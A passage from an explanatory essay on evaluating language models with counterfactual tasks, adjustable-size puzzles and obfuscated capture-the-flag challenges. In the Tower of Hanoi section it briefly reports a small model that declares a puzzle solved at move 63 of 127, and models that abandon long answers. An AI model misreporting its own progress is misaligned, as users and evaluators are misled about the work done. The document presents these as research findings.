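A low score in base nine could mean that the model overlooked the instruction and worked in base ten. The *comprehension check* tests for this by giving the same instruction with an easier question whose answer depends on which rules the model follows. For addition, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base ten but 20 in base nine.

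GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so it could usually identify when to carry. If it had handled each column of a two-digit sum correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would have solved about 81% of the sums, more than twice as many as it did.

The compass task is more striking because GPT-4 gave the check answer and the main answer in the same reply. It stated the reversed directions correctly for all 100 rooms but placed all three objects correctly in only nine, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. It evidently processed the new rule correctly but failed to apply it when placing the objects.

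Passing the check does not show that the altered task is as hard as the usual one. There is some evidence on difficulty for the compass task, where PaLM-2 scored 84% with the usual directions and 91% with the reversed ones. Reversing the directions is therefore not hard in itself, though PaLM-2 may have been more used to other conventions for coordinates. There is no such evidence for base nine. Wu and colleagues point out that musicians often recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it, a step that the original task doesn't require.

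If a model fails the check, its score on the altered task is hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's score fell from 54.0% to 10.6% when list indexing started at 1, but it passed only 25.9% of the checks, so it may not have understood the new numbering. The failed checks don't prove this, because passing one required the model to work out the output of a line of code.

Wu and colleagues did not test people. They hypothesize that people might be slower under unfamiliar rules but would manage with enough time.

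### Letter strings in a strange alphabet

Other researchers did test people, using a type of letter puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most versions of the puzzle, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

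Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar puzzles, and repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet. They argued that if the ability were general, the alphabet should not matter. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, compared alphabets more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and made two more alphabets out of symbols. Every prompt included the full alphabet. They gave the puzzles to three OpenAI models and to 136 people recruited online, each of whom was given 14.

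Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with rearranged letters and worse still with symbols. The models had mostly passed a comprehension check, in which GPT-4 named the next letter in a rearranged alphabet at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93%.

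A larger study, Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), found this contrast only in fairly simple puzzles. It added twists such as reversing the second string, so the solver had to apply the change to l k j i. With one twist, people averaged 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%. People also did much worse when a twist was combined with an alphabet of symbols.

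### Does the altered alphabet test counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argue that the solver has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list to see how they relate, and that language models are bad at counting. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, and compared it with about 200 people on the alphabet that Hodel and West had used. That alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and has q a h v g m in places 13 to 18.

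In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position in the puzzle's reordered alphabet. The letter v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter moves forward two places. The letter f is 7th and t is 9th, so the answer is k w b t. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or that positions mattered.

When GPT-4 could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people. Without code it did much worse, and asking it to reason step by step closed only part of the gap. Webb and colleagues also tested the code version after telling it not to use code. It scored 22.5%, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%, so the improvement came from running code and not from some other difference between the two versions.

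The puzzles were online before this version of GPT-4 finished training, but that doesn't seem to have helped it. In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same title, GPT-4 with code did about as well on a newly shuffled alphabet as on the original one. Without code, an older version whose training ended before the puzzles appeared did about as badly as the newer version.

Human-level performance was not especially high here. Going by the preprint's error counts, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, or 58%. It solved none of the 20 that involved replacing an out-of-place letter, and 6 of the 20 that involved sorting. Many of its errors followed another defensible rule. When x k l y w changes to x y l k w, for example, the intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits. People make many errors of this kind too.

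Lewis and Mitchell argue that the puzzles don't require counting, because a solver needs to know only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. This is a good answer for their own puzzles, in which most changes involve neighbouring letters and GPT-4 could name the neighbours. It works less well for the half of Webb and colleagues' puzzles in which letters are two places apart. GPT-4 identified the distance between two nearby letters only 10.8% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because naming the letter after t when asked is easier than noticing, unprompted, that n comes after t. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4, and Webb and colleagues' alphabet was more thoroughly shuffled.

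Another result is harder to reconcile with the counting explanation. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with one cell missing, where the solver has to find the pattern. When the gap moved from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. The grids don't use an unfamiliar alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the gap in nine out of nine trials. Perhaps it could fill the last cell by continuing the text, which doesn't work for a gap in the middle.

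Lewis and Mitchell's design therefore supports the conclusion that, without tools, the models' success on simple analogies depended on the usual alphabet or layout in a way that people's success did not. It does not show that the models could not reason by analogy, and Webb and colleagues' code experiment is good evidence against that stronger claim. But the code made the puzzle more familiar by turning q a h v into 13, 14, 15, 16. Webb and colleagues accept this and reply that people also solve strange problems by converting them into ones they know. That seems a fair description of the whole system, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well the language model would perform if it could not make the conversion.

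### Blocksworld without the blocks

Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of a task called Blocksworld but changes the words. In the ordinary version, a robot hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a given goal. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues renamed everything, so that picking up a block became "attack", putting it down became "succumb", and "the red block is on the blue block" became something like "object a craves object b". The prompt still states what each action requires and what it changes.

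Renaming the terms in a block-stacking task is a surface change, but it belongs with the counterfactual tasks because the words' usual meanings no longer help and may mislead. The model has to work from the stated rules instead of what it has read about stacking blocks.

Earlier chat models had solved almost none of the disguised problems. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When random strings of characters replaced the invented vocabulary, it solved 37.3%.

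The plans are equally long in all three versions, so longer solutions can't explain the drop. But the disguise probably makes the task harder for people as well as models. A person can picture a stack of blocks, but would find it much harder to track which objects crave which. Without human scores on both versions, we can't tell how much of the 45-point gap comes from dependence on familiar words and how much from the extra effort of working without them. The reasoning model still did far better than its predecessors on a version where familiar words were no help, which suggests that it had done more than memorize plans. These results are for a 2024 model and are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

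### A famous questionnaire with new cut-offs

A well-known name can also lead a model to apply rules from its training instead of those in the task. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire, and clinicians compare the total score with fixed cut-offs. A total of 10, for instance, normally counts as moderate depression. *TEA-Bench-BR* (Estevam, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn clinical rules into correct code, includes a version that keeps the name PHQ-9 but changes four cut-offs. If an agent writes the original cut-offs into its program, the program will run normally but misclassify patients.

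Estevam made three versions of each task. The "real" version has the original name, item order and cut-offs. The "trap" version keeps the original name and order but states altered cut-offs. The "synthetic" version states the same altered cut-offs but has an invented name and shuffled items. Comparing the trap and synthetic versions shows whether the famous name does any harm.

The agents were the 12-billion and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4, an open Google model. Each percentage below comes from 36 attempts, and an attempt counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test.

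| Version | 31B, all tests | 31B, without type tests | 12B, all tests | 12B, without type tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 47.2% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Synthetic | 16.7% | 100.0% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Trap | 52.8% | 100.0% | 27.8% | 83.3% |

Both agents did best on the trap when all tests were included, but the differences came from a few tests of strict data types. For example, the program had to reject True as a questionnaire answer, although Python normally treats True as 1. Without these tests, the larger agent solved everything. The smaller one did slightly worse on the trap than on the synthetic version, a difference of only two attempts.

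Estevam also compared each wrong output on the altered versions with what the original PHQ-9 rules would have given. None of the 48 comparable errors from the larger agent or the 33 from the smaller one matched. The larger agent's 48 errors are weak evidence that it followed the altered rules, because they all came from the type tests, which don't involve cut-offs. Its perfect score on the remaining tests is stronger evidence, because Estevam had confirmed that the hidden tests reject a program with the original cut-offs.

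So these agents followed the written rules even when the task had a famous name. But the rule change was easy to follow, because the specification stated the new cut-offs and gave five worked examples, and the agent only had to copy a few numbers into its code. In base nine, GPT-4 had to suppress a habit and apply an unfamiliar rule at every step. Estevam's result is reassuring about tasks where the agent can copy the new rules, but it is little evidence about tasks like base-nine arithmetic.

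### Ordinary problems in obscure programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, go much further and change almost all the rules of writing a program. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 programming problems in languages invented mostly as jokes or curiosities. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. Each prompt contained the language's documentation, and a solution had to pass all six tests.

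The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript with the same harness, so neither the problems nor the harness caused the low scores in the obscure languages. The table shows the best score in each obscure language across all models and the five main prompting methods.

| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that act on a tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
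| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of symbols that the computer reads in changing directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

Sharma and Chopra tried several ways to help the models. Three solved examples added 0.8 percentage points on average, and allowing eight attempts per problem instead of one made little difference. Letting the model see its program's output and correct the program, up to five times, worked best. GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 80 problems in Befunge-98 that way, all of them among the 20 easiest.

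The errors varied by language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts were not valid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid code, and the most common problem was that the program did the wrong thing. For example, a program might use the right algorithm but move one memory cell too far.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity, and use the number of GitHub projects in each language as a rough measure of how much of it the models have seen. Python has 684,596 projects. But among the five languages, project counts do not predict the scores very well. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, yet the models solved no problems in it. Shakespeare has the fewest projects, but the models scored higher in it than in two of the other languages.

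Sharma and Chopra say that the languages are also hard in themselves. All five are Turing-complete, so they can compute anything Python can, but the program may be long or hard to find. Adding two numbers takes one line of Python. In Brainfuck, the programmer has to read each number one character at a time, convert the characters to quantities, add them by repeated counting, and convert the result back to characters. An experienced Python programmer with a manual would probably do badly too. The 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and a reference group of programmers new to these languages would help to separate the two.

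A smaller change to a language would better separate the effect of an unfamiliar rule from the difficulty of writing the code. For one of their 11 tasks, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that list indices start at 1. Programs in ThonPy are about as long as in Python, and a model has only one new rule to follow. On 53 problems where the indexing matters, GPT-4 wrote a correct program 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. If the models that Sharma and Chopra tested did well in a language like ThonPy, most of their trouble with Befunge-98 would probably come from how hard it is to write. If they still lost 40 percentage points, an unfamiliar rule would be enough to explain a large part of that trouble.

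## Puzzles whose size can be adjusted

In some puzzles, the test maker can change a single number, such as how many discs or blocks there are, and leave the rules alone. This makes it easier to tell what lowers a score than when a test switches from Python to Befunge-98, because those languages differ in so many ways. A generator can produce puzzles of any size, and a short program can check every move of an answer.

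The Tower of Hanoi is the usual example. It has three pegs, with a stack of discs on the first and the largest disc at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and then moves the N − 1 discs on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N discs, then:

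M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. The method is the same for any number of discs, so someone who understands it for three also knows how to move fifteen, but has to write out 4,681 times as many moves. Adding discs therefore makes the answer longer but doesn't necessarily make the reasoning harder.

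Length alone can make scores fall steeply, as in Zhou and colleagues' exercise of ten additions, where one slip spoiled the whole answer. A solver who gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the puzzle with probability p^(2^N − 1). Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. This is what happens to a solver who gets 99% of moves right:

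| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four such puzzles to test reasoning models. The Apple group, which included several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, wanted to control complexity more precisely than mathematics tests allow and to avoid the contamination found in those tests.

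| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where most models' accuracy neared zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg | 2^N − 1 moves | 8 or 9 discs |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
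| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with N | About 30 blocks |

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. A simulator accepted any legal solution, even if longer than necessary.

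Shojaee and colleagues found that on the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero. As the reasoning models approached the size at which they failed, they began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack a general ability to reason beyond a certain complexity.

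They were particularly surprised that models did no better when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. For the Tower of Hanoi, this fits the view that N mainly tests execution. The models had probably seen the well-known method many times, so a reminder would not help them carry out 255 moves without a mistake. The procedure for Checker Jumping is less direct, because it tells the solver to try every legal move and back up from dead ends. Following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution.

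The study had no human participants. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM that welcomed the results, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

### Was there room for the answer?

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the answers were too long to fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for N discs takes 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. Twelve discs need 40,950 tokens, but thirteen need 81,910 and fifteen need 327,670. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all puzzles with more than twelve discs.

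The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's rerun, a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". The automatic scoring counts such an answer as a failure, the same as an answer with an illegal move.

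In reply, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. These were real mistakes, because a model that had simply stopped would have left a short but correct list. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model working on seven discs tries to put disc 5 on disc 3 at move 23, then reports at move 63 that it has solved the puzzle, although the solution takes 127 moves.

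But occasional slips would also cause early mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs and practically none with nine. If its chance of a correct move was always the same, solving 18.2% implies that it got 99.3% of moves right. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of the puzzles with nine discs, or less than one success in 25 attempts. The apparent collapse between eight and nine discs therefore doesn't require any change in how the model reasons.

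Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out an explanation of this kind by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely token. The model then failed at eight discs. However, this setting only removes randomness from the choice of tokens, and a model whose most likely move is wrong once in every 150 will still fail. Another of their results is harder to explain by a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both cases, so something besides length may have mattered.

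Some models often gave up. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on puzzles with up to twelve discs, and used a panel of language models to find answers that abandoned the task as too long or too complex. Such answers made up 73% of the failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lawsen's objection therefore has some merit for two of the main models in the Apple study.

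However, a model that complains about length may still be unable to solve the puzzle. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on correct solutions without such complaints. With seven discs, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two in 30. For this model, unwillingness to continue was evidently not the main obstacle.

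### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The original study kept a boat for three people as the number of pairs rose to six and beyond. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the rule for which puzzles have a solution, where k is the number of people the boat holds:

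- If k is 4 or more, every number of pairs can cross.
- If k is 2 or 3, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross.

A boat for three can therefore take five pairs across but not six. A model that correctly answered that six pairs could not cross would have scored zero.

Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that the puzzle changes at six pairs because the boat then has to hold four people. This is true, but it understates the fault, because the original puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. The researchers also point out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves. This is a good reply, because the unsolvable puzzles cannot explain those failures.

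The early failures did not extend to every model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles, running each ten times. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

The crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats has a much longer solution than the one with five pairs and three seats, but it is much easier. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Each round trip moves one more pair, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings, and every actor stays with their own agent. With three seats, some pairs have to separate, and with five pairs very few sequences of crossings are safe.

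### Asking for code or for one step at a time

Lawsen also asked the models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves for fifteen discs, which is a shorter answer than listing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. This objection is reasonable, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in recursion. But that familiarity is also a problem for their own test, and the code still shows that the models had access to a correct method for puzzles whose solutions they could not write out. Asking for code also makes N irrelevant, because a program that works for three discs works for fifteen. It tests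 whether a model can state the method, while asking for a list of moves also tests whether the model can follow it for thousands of moves.

In another approach, the model must still produce every move, but only a few at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for the next few moves, and repeated this until it finished or made a mistake. It still failed consistently from about eight discs, which a limit on the length of a single reply can't explain. But the model still had to get all 255 moves right to solve the eight-disc puzzle, so a small chance of error on each move could add up as before.

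When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling with only four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports similar loops when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time in a simulator. Both models failed with fewer discs than when they wrote a full list of moves, even though the simulator blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so losing track of the discs was not their only problem. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of discs at which the models began to fail is uncertain.

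Choosing a move from a given position may also be a different task from writing a list of moves. A model writing a list can continue a familiar sequence without examining the pegs, but a model that sees only a position has to work out how much of the plan has been completed. The design in *LEAD* (2026) is better for testing execution alone. The prompt includes the best strategy and the current position, and the model has to give one move and the resulting position.

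A system built around a language model can produce long solutions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that split the Tower of Hanoi into separate steps and solved it with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This shows that reliable execution can depend on how developers organise the work, but not that a model could write the whole list of moves unaided.

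### Do newer models still collapse?

Models released after the Apple study also fail on puzzles beyond some size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the kind of puzzle.

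Utsho and colleagues expected real reasoning to get worse gradually, and they take the sudden drops as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. But the formula they give for compounding errors, p to the power of the number of moves, predicts a steep drop even for a solver who reasons equally well at every size. With a constant error rate per move, success falls from 80% to 20% when the solution becomes about seven times as long. In the Tower of Hanoi, that takes fewer than three extra discs.

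Some drops in accuracy are too steep to be explained by independent slips. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how long a list of repeated symbols a model could count exactly. One leading model was almost always right up to 317 items. Across 294 sets of measurements, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range a tenth as long as the model's limit. Independent slips would spread the fall over a much wider range. But counting requires no planning, so a sudden collapse is not good evidence of a failure to plan either.

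Across 77 models that could run with or without a reasoning mode, switching it on produced a median gain of zero, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Reasoning seems to help more when a model has to connect facts. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) used problems about which items belong to the same group, with up to 144 items. DeepSeek-V3 made many more errors as the problems grew when it did not reason at length, while reasoning models made far fewer.

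None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the sizes at which current models fail may be much larger.

### LPDS: a search for fillings that cause failures

Making a puzzle bigger changes the length of its solution. *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling; Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the solution steps fixed and searches for the names and numbers that make the problem hardest for a particular model.

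They took 100 templates from GSM-Symbolic and 100 each from similar collections in finance and engineering. In one template, the task is to calculate how long a cook takes to peel and sauté some shrimps. If the cook peels 6 a minute and sautés them in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, 90 shrimps take 90 ÷ 6 + (90 ÷ 30) × 10 = 45 minutes. Other versions of the problem change the cook, the food and the four numbers.

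To measure how hard a filling is for a model, Mondorf and colleagues first collect 200 of the model's correct answers to other fillings of the template. As a model writes, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. They take these lists from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and average them over each answer. The 200 averages form a cloud with a centre, μ, and a spread, Σ. If H is the average for the answer to a new filling, its distance from the cloud is:

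MD = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

The formula gives more weight to deviations in directions where correct answers vary little. For example, in one dimension, with a centre of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an answer at 16 would score (6 ÷ 2)² = 9.

The distance predicts mistakes fairly well. For Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a larger distance than a randomly chosen right one 80% of the time on the GSM-Symbolic templates, 74% for finance and 78% for engineering, where chance would be 50%. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own text, did no better than chance. But unlike a demand rating, the distance can differ between models for the same item, because it describes one model's answer rather than the problem.

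The search starts from the original problem or a random filling and repeats these steps 15 times:

1. It changes one slot at a time to make new fillings, and adds some random ones.
2. It estimates their difficulty cheaply from the wording of the question, before the model answers.
3. It selects a batch for closer testing, mostly those with the highest estimates but also some at random.
4. It runs the model on the batch and calculates the distance of each answer from the cloud.
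5. It keeps the 16 fillings with the largest distances and starts again from those.

After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B got none of the retained fillings right on the median GSM-Symbolic template. Mondorf and colleagues also calculated accuracy over all the fillings the search had tried, and compared it with accuracy on the original GSM8K problems. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy dropped by 17.6% on the fillings from the search and by 9.7% on the same number of random fillings. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% on the fillings from the search.

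The difficult fillings were also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on fillings it had answered incorrectly, using either the third with the smallest distances or the third with the largest. Its accuracy on fillings of other templates rose from 69.3% to 72.9% with the easier set and to 83.0% with the harder one.

### Can chosen failures measure ordinary ability?

Items selected because a model fails them cannot show how often it fails in general. Suppose a model solves 95% of the fillings of a template. The search can try up to 3,840 fillings, and the model would fail about 192 of a random set that size. If the search ends with 16 of those failures, the model scores zero on them. A model that solved only half of all the fillings would also score zero on its final 16, so the score would not distinguish the two models.

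The average over all the fillings the search tried is less extreme, but it depends on the number of rounds and how many random fillings the search includes. Mondorf and colleagues say that LPDS captures robustness more accurately than random sampling. This is reasonable if robustness means how well a model does on the fillings where it performs worst. A random sample is a better measure of the share of all fillings that a model can solve.

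The search also gives each model a different test, so the drops of 2.3% and 9.0% do not come from the same items. Testing every model on the fillings found for all of them would make the comparison fairer. The arithmetic can get harder even when the logic stays fixed, as it did with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. Mondorf and colleagues mostly saw small arithmetic errors at medium distances, and saw severe failures only at high distances. Some of the drop may therefore come from arithmetic errors that a calculator would prevent.

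The search is better suited to suggesting what a model finds hard. If many of the failures involved a total above 150, for example, the test maker could generate new fillings with totals above and below 150, without looking at the model's answers. The difference in accuracy between the two sets would be a fair estimate of the effect of large totals. So far, Mondorf and colleagues have tested only Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models. The distance measure also requires access to a model's internal representations, which most companies do not offer for their best models.

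### What a difficulty dial needs

River Crossing shows why a generator should prove that each puzzle has a solution before giving it to a model. A simple rule is enough for some puzzles, such as one from Utsho and colleagues in which the solver measures out an amount of water with two jugs. This is possible only if the amount is no more than the larger jug holds and is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the two capacities. Jugs of 4 and 6 litres, for example, can never measure 5 litres. For other puzzles, the test maker can run an ordinary solver or work backwards from a solution. A solved Rubik's Cube scrambled by legal turns can always be solved again, though a longer scramble may not make it harder, because some turns can undo others.

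The test maker should also state in advance what changing the puzzle's size will affect and by how much. If extra discs only make the answer longer, a model that solves 90% of puzzles with six discs should solve about 81% with seven and 65% with eight. A drop to 20% with seven discs would mean that length doesn't fully explain the result. Without such a prediction, almost any fall in the score can look like a collapse of reasoning.

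Checking that nothing else changes with the puzzle's size is just as important. In the Apple study, the boat held two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger numbers, so going from three pairs to four changed both the number of pairs and the boat's capacity. Even the choice of separator can affect the result. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, one leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs did.

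Adding a disc to the Tower of Hanoi lengthens the answer and gives the solver another disc to track. A test maker could separate these effects by starting a ten-disc puzzle with the five largest discs already on the third peg. The remaining five discs would need 31 moves, the same as in an ordinary five-disc puzzle. If a model did worse on the ten-disc version, the cause would be the extra discs, not the length of the answer.

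## Software and security tasks rewritten for agents

An AI agent that repairs software works in a much larger environment than a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which fits into a single prompt. The environment has hundreds of files, a command line, tools for searching and editing, and usually automatic tests. The agent may not open every file, so changing one may make no difference to a particular attempt.

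Test makers can alter the code the agent reads, the tests that score its work, or the request it receives. They rewrite the code to see whether the agent still succeeds when a task looks different. They can alter the tests or the request to study how the agent behaves when its instructions conflict or the user gives bad advice.

Such an environment is too large to check by reading it, so test makers often rely on a *reference solution*, a correct answer stored with the base task. For a repair task, this is usually the change that the project's own developers made. The test maker runs it on each variant, and if it succeeds, the variant can be solved. This check would have caught the impossible river crossings in the Apple study. But the check doesn't show that the solution is as easy to find as before, because running a stored answer doesn't involve searching for one.

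### Twenty-four versions of a security challenge

A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise in which the solver exploits a weakness planted in a program to recover a secret string called the flag. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites the Python code of such a challenge without changing what the code does. The method that recovered the flag from the original therefore works on every version, and the tool confirms this by running the reference solution.

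Evolve-CTF makes three kinds of change:

- It gives the program's variables, functions and classes new names.
- It inserts material that has no effect, such as loops that never run, redundant conditions, unused functions or misleading comments. It can also insert a smaller amount of all four.
- It passes the program through PyObfuscator, a separate tool that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the file.

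Each challenge has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, because there are six choices of insertion (counting none), each with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation. The versions form a tree with the original at the root, and every other version adds one change to its parent. For example, the renamed program with loops has the renamed program as its parent. The two differ only in the loops, so the difference in their success rates measures how loops affect success on the renamed program. A comparison with the original would mix the effects of renaming and loops.

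Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They ran four of them again with a high reasoning setting, which made little difference. Each of these 13 configurations attempted every version of 16 challenges five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for all 24 versions.

| Inserted material | Original names | New names | Original names, obfuscated | New names, obfuscated |
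|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 96.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Conditions | 95.1 | 91.0 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Functions | 94.3 | 89.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Loops | 88.5 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| All four | 64.0 | 55.7 | 24.7 | 24.2 |

Renaming alone lowered the success rate by only 0.7 points, and adding comments to the renamed program lowered it by another 1.2. Adding loops lowered the rate by 9.5 points for the original program but by 16.1 for the renamed one. Perhaps meaningful names help an agent tell the real code from the padding, though it can manage without them when there is no padding.

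Together, the four insertions cause a 34.0-point loss, about twice the sum of their separate losses (17.1 points). Evolve-CTF uses less of each insertion when combining them to keep the total amount of added code about the same, so code length alone is unlikely to explain the larger loss.

### More work within the same budget

Honarvar and colleagues started with 38 Python challenges from two public collections and kept only the 21 that four earlier models had reliably solved. They then excluded five, some because they contained deliberate syntax errors and others because the reference solution was faulty or was not a program. Starting from solved challenges makes sense, because nothing can be learned from making an unsolved one harder. But the 98% success rate on the originals is not typical of such challenges, and it left almost no room for any change to raise the score.

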